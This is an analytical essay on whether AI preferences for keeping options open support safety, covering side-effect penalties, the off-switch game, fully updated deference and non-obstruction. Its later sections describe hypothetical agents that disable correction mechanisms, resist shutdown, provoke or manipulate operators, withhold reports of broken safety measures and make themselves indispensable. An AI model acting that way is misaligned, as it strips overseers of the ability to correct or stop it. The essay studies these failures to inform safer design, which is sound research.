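Suppose an AI has exactly the right two tastes, one for paperclips and one for staples, and gives a staple point one two-millionth of the weight of a paperclip point. On Armstrong's figures, A scores 100, B 100.00005, C 100.5 and D 100.5005. The AI strictly prefers B to A and D to C, in both cases because it values having a later choice in case it comes to want staples. It still chooses D, but would choose B if it gave staples five times as much weight. Both versions of the AI have the same two tastes and meet Kreps's conditions, so their preferences for flexibility are equally consistent, and they differ only in how much they care about staples.

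Suppose an AI with a richer preference for flexibility ranks every menu, including those with gambles, just as an AI that cares about staples would. Then, by Dekel and colleagues' uniqueness theorem, every list of tastes that fits its choices includes the staple maximiser's taste, with a positive weight. This AI chooses well, but only because its preference for flexibility already includes concern for the later goal. An AI with a simpler preference, made up of Kreps's two conditions and a liking for longer menus, lacks that concern and can choose D. The designer must either put the later goal into the preference for flexibility or do without its protection.

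This dilemma depends on considering the full range of menus. With only a few menus, an AI that objected only to the deaths D would cause might choose as a caring AI would, but other options could ruin staples without killing anyone.

### Whether acting as if one cared is enough

A defender of flexibility might accept all this but say that the AI's concern for future values isn't literal. The AI acts as if it gave weight to staples, but its designer may never have written anything about staples into it. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether their formula describes how the agent actually thinks. The agent may foresee its possible tastes and average over them, or it may be unable to imagine its future at all and merely choose as if it had done so.

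Whether flexibility can replace concern for later values doesn't depend much on the mechanism behind an AI's choices. If those choices give the staple goal enough weight across every menu the AI might face, people who later want staples will do as well as they would under an AI that consciously thought about them. It would be odd to say that the AI did this without concern for later values, just as it would be odd to say that a consistent gambler had no opinion about the horses because he had never written down the odds.

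But not every taste in the formula is a standard that the agent may later hold. Nehring notes in *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* that the same kind of ranking may come from uncertainty about future preferences or from an intrinsic liking for freedom of choice. Nehring and Puppe suggest that the tastes could be points of view that a person holds at the same time, or preferences that she thinks reasonable but will certainly never have. Someone may even enjoy imagining that she will do many things while knowing that she won't. A diner who always orders the steak but likes to read a long menu first acts as if she might want the soup, though she never will. Her as-if concern would count as concern for future values only if the tastes in the formula matched the ones that later governed her orders, which Ahn and Sarver's two questions test.

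Monotonicity can look like concern for future values for the same reason. An agent that wants its later choices to meet its present standard will sometimes pay to remove an option, as Nora did with the ten-year contract. An agent that never does this may have accepted that its later self's judgement counts, but it may instead not expect to change, or it may like having many options enough to tolerate what its later self chooses.

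A few choices can also mislead an operator about what an AI values. An AI with a large enough bonus for open outcomes and an AI that gives staples enough weight both choose B from Armstrong's first three options. Until D became available, an operator who saw only that choice could describe both as acting as if they cared about staples.

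## Measures of flexibility that ignore what the options are worth

An AI has value-blind flexibility if it prefers more options, or more varied ones, regardless of how good they are by the standards that may apply later. An AI that gets a bonus for every open outcome is one example. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) showed that the only rule satisfying three plausible axioms about freedom is what they call the "naive principle of simply counting". Counting looks crude, but a designer who wants a subtler measure would have to reject at least one of those axioms.

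### Why three axioms lead to counting

Suppose Ana can get home from work by walking, cycling, taking the bus or hopping on one leg, and we want to rank menus of these options by how much freedom they give her. The axioms are:

1. All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them gives her a choice.
2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. If we add the same new option to two menus, or take away an option that both contain, their ranking stays the same.

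Under these axioms, a choice between walking and cycling ties with a choice between the bus and hopping, although the two menus have no option in common. By the first axiom, walking alone ties with the bus alone. If we add cycling to both, walking-or-cycling ties with bus-or-cycling. Cycling alone also ties with hopping alone, and if we add the bus to both, bus-or-cycling ties with bus-or-hopping. Both original menus therefore tie with bus-or-cycling, and so with each other.

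The same steps work for any two menus of equal length. The second axiom ranks walking-or-cycling above walking alone, so if we add the bus to both, a menu of three options ranks above a menu of two. Repeating this step shows that a longer menu always ranks above a shorter one. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) gives the full proof, which also assumes that the ranking is transitive.

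Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakens the axioms to find out which one is responsible. If we require only that a second option not make Ana less free, one more ranking becomes possible, in which all menus tie. If we also allow a strict ranking of two menus to become a tie when the same option is added to both, and drop the rule about taking options away, we can stop counting at some limit, so that, for example, all menus with three or more options tie. None of these rankings depends on what the options are. Foster concludes that the first axiom is key.

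### Good options and dreadful ones

The economist Amartya Sen rejected that axiom. In a passage that Barberà and colleagues quote, Sen compares being allowed only to walk home with being allowed only to hop home, and finds it absurd to call the two equally free when he would rather walk. The objection is just as strong for longer menus, since under the counting rule a choice between hopping, crawling and rolling home offers more freedom than a choice between walking and cycling.

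The number of options may still matter, even for someone who always gets their favourite. Sen (1987) points out in *Freedom of Choice* that a person who fasts differs from a person who starves, because the one who fasts could have eaten. Taking away the food would deprive the person fasting of an option they were not going to use. But Sen also says that weighing a person's different capabilities against one another is "inescapably evaluational".

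Foster describes several ways to combine the number of options on a menu with the menu's quality, meaning the quality of its best option. One rule ranks menus by quality and uses number to break ties, and another does the reverse. A more cautious rule ranks one menu above another only if it does at least as well in both respects. We could also average the two scores. Armstrong's options B and D have two outcomes each, so quality decides between them under all these rules. D ranks higher by the paperclip standard, and B ranks higher by the staple standard. Adding quality to the count therefore helps only if the designer already has the right standard of quality.

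Foster also considers an agent with several possible preferences, and ranks one menu above another only if the first is at least as good under every preference. This leaves B and D unranked, since D is better for paperclips and B for staples. To settle such cases, the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed giving each preference a probability and averaging over them, which again gives a sum like Kreps's.

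A designer who doesn't trust the agent's preferences might instead consider what any reasonable person could want. Barberà and colleagues describe a proposal by Jones and Sugden, in which a new option adds freedom only if some reasonable person would prefer it to everything else on the menu. This conflicts with the axiom that all menus with only one option offer equal freedom. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Then adding walking to a menu of hopping increases freedom, but adding hopping to a menu of walking does not. The menu with both options therefore offers more freedom than hopping alone and the same freedom as walking alone, so walking alone must offer more freedom than hopping alone.

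In *Ranking opportunity sets on the basis of their freedom of choice*, Gravel (1998) finds a more general difficulty for people who care both about what they choose and about the menu they choose it from, and who think a menu offers more freedom than any smaller menu inside it. If their preferences must also fit an ordinary ranking of the options, they can be transitive only if freedom has no importance of its own. In a working paper of the same title, Gravel reports a similar problem for rankings of menus.

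Suppose Ana likes the bus and the tram equally and hopping least. A menu of the bus and hopping ranks above the bus alone because it contains the bus and another option. Neither menu includes the tram, so we compare the tram with the best option in each. That option is the bus both times, so the tram ties with both menus, even though one menu is better than the other.

Measuring how different the options are, instead of how good, doesn't avoid such problems. In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, van Hees (2004) examined several rankings of this kind and found that each leads to an impossibility result. In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, Gustafsson (2020) argues that the conditions freedom should meet if it is valuable for its own sake contradict one another. If so, open options matter because of what somebody may later want to do with them, which a measure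 that ignores value leaves out.

### Keeping states within reach

People who build AI agents have a practical reason to want a measure that ignores what the options are worth. A designer who tells a robot to carry a box across a room can't list everything it should leave intact on the way. A general penalty for closing off options might keep the robot from breaking a vase even if the designer never mentioned it.

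Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed such a penalty. They compare the states an agent can still reach with those it could reach from a baseline, such as the state that would have followed if it had done nothing. The relative reachability penalty is the average loss over all states:

penalty = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0).

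Here s is the agent's current state, b is the baseline, and the sum runs over every state y in the set S. R(s; y) measures how easily the agent can get from s to y. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can reach y and 0 if it can't. The discounted version gives a lower score to states that take longer to reach. The agent maximises its task reward minus β times the penalty.

In this invented example, a robot stands in the top left square of a grid with two rows of three squares. It has to get to the top right square, and a vase stands in between. The direct route takes two moves and breaks the vase, while the detour through the bottom row takes four. The robot can be in any of the other five squares while the vase is intact, and in any of the six once it is broken, which makes 11 states. It can reach all 11 from the start but only six after breaking the vase, so the penalty for breaking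 it is 5/11, or 0.45. If each move loses the robot 1 point and the penalty is weighted by β, the robot takes the detour when β is above 4.4.

That figure depends on how the designer describes a broken vase. Suppose the shards can lie in ten patterns, and the robot can push them from any pattern into any other. There are now 60 broken states and still five intact ones, so breaking the vase puts 5 of 65 states out of reach. The penalty falls to 0.08, and β has to exceed 26 for the robot to leave the vase intact, even though people value the vase as much as before.

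Krakovna and colleagues tested the relative reachability penalty in gridworlds, which are simulated worlds of a few squares, with agents that learned over 10,000 practice episodes. In one, a box blocks the way to a goal worth 50 points. Pushing the box down gives the shortest route but traps it in a corner. Pushing it to the right takes slightly longer but lets the agent move it again. An agent with no penalty pushed the box into the corner, and so did agents with an older penalty that depends only on whether they can return to the baseline state. Moving the box in either direction makes that return impossible, so the older penalty was the same for both routes, just as it would be for breaking one vase or a hundred. Agents with the relative reachability penalty pushed the box to the right.

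For each test, Krakovna and colleagues chose the penalty strength, β, that performed best on a measure, hidden from the agent, of what the designer really wanted. The penalty was defined without any preference about boxes, but its strength depended partly on the designer's values.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals, which the designer supplies alongside the main task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

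penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s),

where R is the reward for its main task. The scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary goals don't matter. Gains in ability count as well as losses, mainly so that the agent has no incentive to dodge a shutdown.

The auxiliary goals can even be random. In the experiments, each one gave every state a random score between 0 and 1. The grid with 11 states shows why this might work. If the robot can achieve, under each goal, the highest score among the states still within its reach, that score averages 0.92 before the vase breaks and 0.86 afterwards. Breaking the vase lowers the achievable score for a goal only if the state with the highest score has an intact vase, which has a probability of 5/11. With five random goals, there is a 95 per cent chance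 that it lowers the score for at least one of them. If the description of the states distinguishes ten patterns of shards, the chance drops to 33 per cent.

Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds, using 30 random goals by default. In one, the agent could trap a crate in a corner, and in another it could bump into a person pacing across its path. An ordinary learning agent did both, while an agent with the full penalty did neither and still reached its goal. The penalized agent also left a moving pallet alone, did not put a vase back in danger after rescuing it, and passed a test with an off-switch.

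As few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals increase and decrease together. For example, damaging expensive equipment makes it harder to produce every kind of widget the equipment could make. In the grid, the abilities are connected just because the broken vase rules out so many states.

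The penalty can also be too strong. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal. Reaching it would have ended the episode and left the agent unable to pursue any of the auxiliary goals, so the penalty outweighed the reward.

Turner and colleagues' agent did better than one that used relative reachability, which failed the tests with the rescued vase and the off-switch. But Turner and colleagues attribute the difference to the baseline they chose and how they counted gains, and they expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same choices. The results therefore do not show that it is better to preserve goals than states.

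### Influence over later states

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence its later states. In symbols,

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′),

where A is the agent's choice of actions from state s, S′ is the state that results, and the maximum covers every way of assigning probabilities to the actions. I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that the choice of actions gives about the resulting state. A switch that reliably turns a lamp on or off gives 1 bit of empowerment, and a switch that makes no difference to the lamp gives none.

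If chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. The robot in the grid can reach all 11 states in four moves, so its empowerment is 3.46 bits. After it breaks the vase, it can reach only six states in four moves, so its empowerment falls to 2.58 bits.

It is unclear whether more empowerment makes an agent safer. Krakovna and colleagues expect that an agent maximising empowerment would avoid irreversible damage, but would also interfere with people's actions when those actions would make some states unreachable. Amodei and colleagues considered minimising empowerment instead, reasoning that agents with more control tend to have larger side effects. Turner and colleagues reply that the measure depends too much on how the designer encodes the agent's actions. A penalty for losing empowerment would also miss some damage, since an agent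 could destroy one thing and gain control over another without changing its total empowerment.

### A harmful menu with as many open paths

Suppose Armstrong's AI can also wait, and waiting keeps all four of its options available. A's outcome is also one of B's outcomes, and C's is also one of D's, so there are four different outcomes in all. The simplest version of each measure gives these scores.

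| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of open outcomes | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Empowerment, in bits | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Relative reachability penalty | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Average change in attainable utility, per random goal | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.3 | 0.13 |

Every measure gives B and D the same score, so D stays ahead on paperclips, as it did under the bonus for open outcomes.

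Relative reachability tracks which outcomes the AI loses, but it gives each lost outcome the same weight. B rules out two ways of wrecking the world and D rules out two ways of leaving it intact, so the AI receives the same penalty for both. When every state is reachable from the baseline, this version of relative reachability amounts to counting the states that remain.

Under a single random goal, one option is better than the other, because the outcome with the highest score is equally likely to belong to B or to D.

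The box and crate experiments show that a penalty can prevent harm that removes options, as real destruction often does. They give no evidence about harm that leaves as many options open as before.

Another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests does separate the two. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer while the agent crosses the room. Eating the sushi is irreversible. An agent with a relative reachability penalty that compared the current state with the starting state took the dish off the belt, which kept more states within reach but left the customer hungry. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is taking the sushi, this agent scored 0, and an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

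The agent left the sushi alone once the penalty compared its state with what would have happened if it had done nothing. That baseline involves a value judgement, because it treats whatever would have happened anyway as acceptable. This is sensible in a restaurant but not always elsewhere. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car makes no difference compared with a crash, so the agent would not be penalized for it.

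### How the choice of auxiliary goals brings values back

Attainable utility preservation can rule out D if the designer chooses the right auxiliary goals. Suppose they are paperclips and staples, scored with Armstrong's figures and without the scaling. If the AI waits, it can still get up to 101 paperclip points or 100 staple points. B lowers the paperclip maximum by 1 and doesn't change the staple maximum, so its penalty is 1. D lowers only the staple maximum, but by 999,100. The AI therefore prefers B to D if λ exceeds about one in a million, but only because the designer knew that staples might matter and included them as an auxiliary goal.

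This isn't quite the same as caring about staples, because the penalty applies to changes in either direction. The AI would also hesitate to make staples much easier to produce.

With random goals, the designer doesn't have to know about staples, but the penalty protects them only as far as the random goals depend on them. This may be enough to protect a power supply, which almost any goal requires. It works poorly for something that only a few goals require, such as the White Cliffs of Dover, because losing it has little effect on an average over many goals. Drawing more random goals makes the average more accurate but doesn't give the cliffs more weight.

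Turner and colleagues suggest a less arbitrary way to choose auxiliary goals in more complex settings. A designer could first train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and use those tasks as the auxiliary goals for a more ambitious task. The agent would then avoid breaking vases, making messes and damaging the equipment. This list of tasks is much shorter than a list of every possible accident, but someone still has to choose what goes on it.

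In later experiments, researchers chose the goals differently. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder set of tests based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live or die according to simple rules. It warned that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed further research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) then applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. Learning to pursue random goals there would have taken an enormous amount of practice, so the goal came from an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress what the agent observes, in this case into one number.

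Nobody picked this goal by hand, but it isn't neutral, because the number reflects whatever helped the network summarise the scenes it saw during random exploration. That may or may not include the patterns people want to keep.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes rewarding an agent for staying able to do tasks that people may give it later. This comes close to what an operator wants from flexibility, but the paper leaves open which tasks to include, and suggests learning them from human feedback. For relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues similarly propose giving each state a weight learned from people, since we often value access to some states much more than others. With these weights, the penalty could distinguish D from B, but it would no longer be value-blind.

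*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of Turner and colleagues' penalty but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers, which may be smaller AI models or simple safety checks. The penalty's weight rises after a bad outcome and falls after a safe one, which keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes close to a target. People still have to define what counts as a bad outcome, and if the first one is as bad as D, raising the weight afterwards is too late.

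## Whether an agent that keeps its options open accepts correction

Operators who notice a dangerous plan in time can stop it if the AI lets them. An off-switch is an open option, so we might expect an agent that values flexibility to leave it alone. In one well-known model, the agent does leave it alone, for the same reason that the planner with the forest waited for more information.

### The off-switch game

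*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot three choices. It can carry out a plan at once, without consulting the person it works for. It can propose the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off. The robot wants whatever is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is.

Stuart Russell, a co-author, later illustrated the game with a hotel booking, and *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) works through the numbers. Rob, an AI assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the benefit to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, and doing nothing is worth 0. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice will approve, in which case the booking benefits her by 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses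 and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, so leaving the choice to Alice is worth 8 more than booking at once.

That 8 is a quasi-option value. If F is Alice's benefit and the alternative is worth 0, the formula for the forest gives E[max(F, 0)] − max(E[F], 0) = 18 − 10 = 8. The Dixit–Pindyck value is also 8, because asking does not reduce the payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a robot never does worse by waiting, as long as the person chooses rationally. If the robot assigns some probability to the plan helping and some to it doing harm, waiting is strictly better.

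But Rob asks only because it already cares about Alice. Suppose it instead earns 5 points of its own for every booking and gives her benefit no weight. Booking at once is then worth 5 and asking only 3, so Rob books, even though it knows as much about Alice as before. If Rob also counts her benefit, with weight *w*, booking at once is worth 5 + 10*w* and asking is worth 3 + 18*w*, so Rob asks when *w* exceeds 0.25.

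Rob must also be unsure of something it can learn from Alice's answer. If her answers were unrelated to her benefit, Rob would do at least as well by choosing for itself. Rob also has no reason to ask if it already knows that the booking is worth 10 to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off-switch.

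The incentive to ask shrinks quickly as Rob becomes more confident that booking will benefit Alice. In another of Neth's examples, Rob thinks her benefit lies between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5, so asking adds only 0.5. Rob may also mishear Alice, or she may not say what she wants. If more than about 1.2 per cent of answers are wrong, Rob does better to book without asking. If the range is −40 to 60, he does better to ask unless more than about 31 per cent of answers are wrong.

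If 2 per cent of answers were wrong, the confident Rob could ask Alice, hear "no", and still expect the booking to benefit her by about 2.8. It would expect to lose that benefit by obeying her, although it would lose nothing by listening. Neth therefore separates the value of learning from the value of deferring, and doubts that every AI would value learning. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead it. An agent that isn't certain it will revise its beliefs correctly may prefer this too, and exact revision is too hard to compute in general.

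A designer could try to keep Rob permanently unsure, but a robot that ignores good evidence about what people want serves them badly. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the resulting loss grew as the robot had more plans to choose from.

### When the robot has nothing left to learn

Rob might learn exactly what the booking is worth to Alice by studying her past trips instead of asking her. It could then book only when she would have approved, which is worth 18 on average before Rob knows the answer. Asking her would add nothing, so the value of deferring disappears, as the forest's quasi-option value does once the news has arrived. This is the problem of fully updated deference, which researchers at MIRI raised against the off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves pointed out that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn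 what it needed, and then decide.

If Rob has learned what Alice really values, no harm follows. The problem arises when the method of learning is itself mistaken. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI whose designers meant it to satisfy people's preferences, but which ended up with the goal of filling the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Its uncertainty about the colour gives people no lasting control over it, because once it asks and they say red, it makes red paperclips.

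In a second example from the same article, an AI has two equally likely theories of what people want: red paperclips and yellow staples. Suppose that, by the standard the AI is trying to learn, making the right one is worth 100 and making the wrong one is worth nothing. Guessing is then worth 50 on average, and making half of each is also worth 50. If people would achieve 60 by that standard after switching the AI off, it does better to let them than to guess or make half of each. But it can do better still by staying on, finding out which theory is right, and scoring 100. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist being switched off before it has learned anything.

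Russell replied that a rule for learning what people want is progress, just as a proven algorithm for square roots is better than guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI agreed that such a rule could bring researchers closer to an AI that never needs correcting. But he argued that if the rule leads to the wrong values, the AI will pursue them and will not let anyone shut it down. Russell maintained that an AI that starts with weak assumptions and revises them gradually would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper.

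Whether an uncertain AI accepts correction depends largely on whether its initial beliefs include the truth. If they give some probability to what people actually value, and the AI reasons well, enough evidence should lead it to the truth, and by then it may need little correction. If they exclude the truth, more evidence won't help. Suppose Rob's designers forgot that hotels cost money, so that Rob is certain the booking is worth between 5 and 60 to Alice. Rob would then see any refusal as a slip on Alice's part and have no reason to give her the chance to refuse, even though this is when she most needs the off-switch. Rob's uncertainty therefore protects Alice only against mistakes its designers allowed for, and only until Rob has resolved that uncertainty.

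### An agent with an aim of its own

Rob at least wanted to serve Alice. An agent with a fixed aim of its own loses options when its operators correct it, because it can no longer steer towards the outcomes it would have chosen. Turner, who worked on attainable utility preservation, examined this loss in a very small environment.

The environment has three places, A, B and C. The agent starts at B and moves for ten steps, and its reward depends only on where it ends up. On the first step it can disable the mechanism its operators would use to correct it. If it does, it can then move freely among all three places until the end. Otherwise, the operators replace its policy with one that always moves to A.

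Suppose first that the reward can depend both on where the agent ends up and on whether the operators corrected it. There are then four possible endings: A after a correction, and A, B or C without one. The agent strictly prefers to allow correction only if the corrected ending has the highest reward of the four. Any four rewards can be assigned to the endings in 24 orders, and the corrected ending has strictly the highest reward in at most 1/4 of them.

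If the reward depends only on the place, the agent compares three endings, and A is strictly best in at most 1/3 of the orders. Even when A is best, the agent is indifferent to correction, since it could disable the mechanism and walk to A itself. With a hundred places, the two bounds fall to 1/101 and 1/100.

Rewarding an AI for keeping its own options open gives it an added reason to disable the means of correction. If the agent gets a bonus λ for each place it can still reach after its first step, disabling the mechanism earns 2λ more than allowing correction, because it leaves three places open instead of one. The agent that liked A best, and was indifferent without the bonus, now resists. If the reward also depends on whether the agent is corrected, an agent that preferred the corrected ending now accepts correction only if it values that ending above the best alternative by more than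 2λ.

One could instead count everything the agent's body could physically do. Replacing the agent's goal needn't remove any of these possibilities, so the count might stay the same. An agent that counted this way would have no objection, on grounds of flexibility, to becoming a staple maximiser. It would still object to being switched off, because a machine that is off can do nothing.

The fractions give equal weight to every assignment of rewards to endings, whereas designers choose rewards for a purpose, so they don't estimate how many real AIs would resist. They are also calculated for an agent that plans perfectly, knows it will have to follow the new policy after a correction, and has time to reach every place. Turner later warned that the result, though technically correct, has little practical bearing on alignment, because rewards in training shape an AI's behaviour without necessarily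 becoming its goal.

Another assumption is that the operators' correction doesn't depend on what the agent does. If it does, the agent has less reason to avoid correction, because one of the available corrections may suit it. An agent that wanted C, for example, might get the operators to decide to send it to C. The operators would still have corrected the agent, but they would not have controlled which correction they made.

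### Why one ranking cannot welcome every correction

Operators who haven't decided what they want need an agent that accepts correction towards A, B or C, whichever they choose, so one that accepts only corrections towards A is of little use to them. If the agent's reward depends only on where it ends up, it can't strictly prefer being sent to A over disabling the correction mechanism. It would have to rank A above every place it could reach after disabling the mechanism, and A is one of those places.

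We could instead require only that allowing correction is never worse than resisting it. The agent must then rank A at least as high as B and C to accept a correction to A. Corrections to B and C require the same of those options, so the agent must rank all three equally. It accepts every correction, but only because it doesn't care where it ends up, so it also has no reason to do anything useful.

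If the reward can also depend on whether a correction took place, a designer can rank all the corrected endings above all the uncorrected ones. This works in Turner's environment, where the agent then strictly prefers every correction to resisting. But suppose the operators are content and will leave the agent alone unless it provokes them. The agent still ranks the corrected endings higher, so it has a reason to provoke the operators into correcting it, even though they only wanted it to accept the corrections they chose to make.

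*Does broad corrigibility imply VNM-incoherence?*, an online discussion of Turner's result, gives a simpler example of the problem. (VNM stands for John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose axioms underlie expected utility.) An agent in a hallway is supposed to walk right when a switch is set to R and left when it is set to L. While the agent is walking right, someone sets the switch to L, then later back to R. The agent turns round twice and passes the same spot again, with the switch again set to R. If each step raised the agent's utility and no turn of the switch lowered it, that spot would have to have higher utility the second time, which is impossible under a fixed utility function over states. If turning the switch did lower the agent's utility, the agent would have a motive to guard the switch.

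The argument concerns rankings of states, so participants in the discussion suggested scoring the whole path instead, including each action, and penalising the act of disabling the mechanism. One objection was that this forbids only bad actions the designer already knows about. The agent might also still manipulate its operators, since the score would not penalise manipulation. Other designs put acceptance of correction directly into the goal, as Hudson does with a bonus for accepting updates, or rank deference above the agent's task, as Nayebi proposes in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*.

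### When attainable utility preservation accepts the off-switch

Attainable utility preservation penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. The penalty doesn't refer to operators, but it can make an agent accept being switched off. In the gridworld that tests this, the agent earns a reward for reaching a goal, but it will be switched off after two time steps unless it steps on a tile that disables the switch.

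Suppose there are five auxiliary goals, each worth 0.8 to an agent that stays on and nothing to one that is off. Reaching the main goal is worth 1. If the agent does nothing, it is soon switched off, but if it disables the switch, it can pursue all five auxiliary goals, a total change of 4. Without scaling, the penalty for disabling the switch is 4λ, so the agent lets itself be switched off when λ is above 0.25.

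If the penalty counted only lost options, it would be zero here, and the agent would disable the switch to reach its goal. The agent accepts correction only because the penalty also makes it reluctant to gain options, and that reluctance is nearly the opposite of a preference for flexibility.

The penalty favours correction here partly because it is measured against a baseline of doing nothing, and the operators have arranged for an idle agent to be switched off. This arrangement reflects something about what they want, and if they change it, the penalty changes too. In Turner's environment, an agent whose operators will send it to A by default is penalised for avoiding A, and one whose operators will send it to C is penalised for avoiding C. A fixed ranking of final states could not favour both corrections, but the penalty can because it depends on what would have happened if the agent had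 done nothing.

The same dependence limits the method. Suppose the operators plan to switch the agent off in an hour. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch a minute later, so its auxiliary goals look almost equally achievable whether it waits or acts now, and the penalty for disabling the switch is close to zero. The penalty is large only if doing nothing leads to a shutdown almost at once.

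The baseline can also discourage correction. An agent might find a fault in its own software when its operators would switch it off at once if it told them and leave it running if it didn't. Reporting the fault would then reduce its ability to pursue the auxiliary goals by 4. Disabling the switch in the gridworld increased that ability by 4, so both actions incur the same penalty. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to tell its operators about broken safety measures, but the penalty would give this agent a reason not to.

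### Leaving options to the operators

So far, flexibility has meant the agent's own options, but operators want to keep theirs. A child who locks a parent out of the house gains options but leaves the parent with fewer. A designer might therefore ask the AI to preserve people's options, regardless of what happens to its own.

Turner proposed a condition of this kind called non-obstruction. Let S be a set of goals that people might turn out to have. For each goal P in S, let V(P, on) be how well people would do by P if they pursued it with the AI running, and V(P, off) how well they would do without it. The AI is non-obstructive with respect to S if

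V(P, on) ≥ V(P, off) for every P in S.

Turner thinks people want corrigible AI mainly because being able to correct an AI lets them stop it from getting in their way, whatever they turn out to want. But an AI that gave its operators a large sum of money and then shut itself down could stay out of their way without anybody ever correcting it.

Suppose that, without Armstrong's AI, people could get 50 points by the paperclip standard or 50 by the staple standard, depending on which they pursued. Option B passes the non-obstruction test because it gives them 100 either way. Option D fails because it gives them 101 if they want paperclips but −999,000 if they want staples. Non-obstruction therefore distinguishes B from D, which counting outcomes could not do. As with the auxiliary goals, this works only if someone has included staples in S.

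The condition is also stricter than it looks, as a critic of Turner's proposal pointed out, because it forbids any loss on any goal in S. Suppose people haven't yet worked out whether they want P or Q. Left alone, they would follow a plan that scores 100 by Q and 40 by P. The AI knows of another plan that scores 99 by Q and 95 by P. If the two goals are equally likely, telling people about this plan raises the average score from 70 to 97. But it also lowers the Q score from 100 to 99, so a non-obstructive AI must not tell them. If people were about to rush into a narrow goal by mistake, the AI might have to help them do it before they had time to reconsider.

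Turner agreed with the critic that a small margin would deal with the likely cases. If the AI had to preserve only 98 per cent of what people could achieve without it, it could recommend the better plan.

V also depends on how well people would pursue each goal, and a margin doesn't solve this problem. If the calculation assumes that people plan perfectly, the AI can leave them with one safe route that only a perfect planner would find. The calculation would then show no loss, even though in practice they may lose everything. Turner answered that non-obstruction is a way to understand why we want to be able to correct AI, and was never meant as a rule for an AI to follow. That answers the criticism of the concept, but a designer still has to find a rule.

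Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give a formal version and prove what it requires. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a user spends with it, which might talk the user out of leaving or open a new chat window when asked to stop. They call an agent obedient if it shuts down whenever the user asks, and a user vigilant if they ask whenever they can expect shutdown to be better than letting the agent continue.

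In this version, an agent is non-obstructive if letting it run, subject to the user's instructions, is at least as good for the user as shutting it down. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and keeps its user vigilant if and only if it remains non-obstructive under every change in the user's values and behaviour that leaves the user just as vigilant. Obedience alone is not enough, because a chatbot could obey every instruction and still manipulate the user into never asking it to stop.

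Guessing correctly what the user wants is not enough either. Suppose the chatbot manipulates users into giving the wrong instruction, but works out what each of them really wants and does that, so it shuts down whenever it should. If a user later cares only about being obeyed, the chatbot fails them completely, because it does the opposite of what they say. An obedient chatbot with a vigilant user would have satisfied this new preference. The theorem therefore gives a precise reason to value correction above good guesses when values may change.

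There is still a loophole, because the agent can make itself indispensable. Suppose an AI has taken over a city's power supply, and leaving it on is worth −50 to the city while switching it off is worth −80. The AI would obey a request to shut down, but a vigilant official won't make one because shutting it down would be worse than letting it run. The AI is therefore non-obstructive in Carey and Everitt's sense, even though the city would have been better off if nobody had built it.

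Option D can pass in the same way. Once the AI has carried it out, the staple standard gives −1,000,000 if nothing more happens and −999,000 if the AI stays on to repair what it can, so operators who want staples should leave it running. To rule this out, Carey and Everitt require the agent to be cautious: the user must expect at least a neutral result, set at 0, if it shuts down. D fails this requirement because shutting down after it gives −1,000,000.

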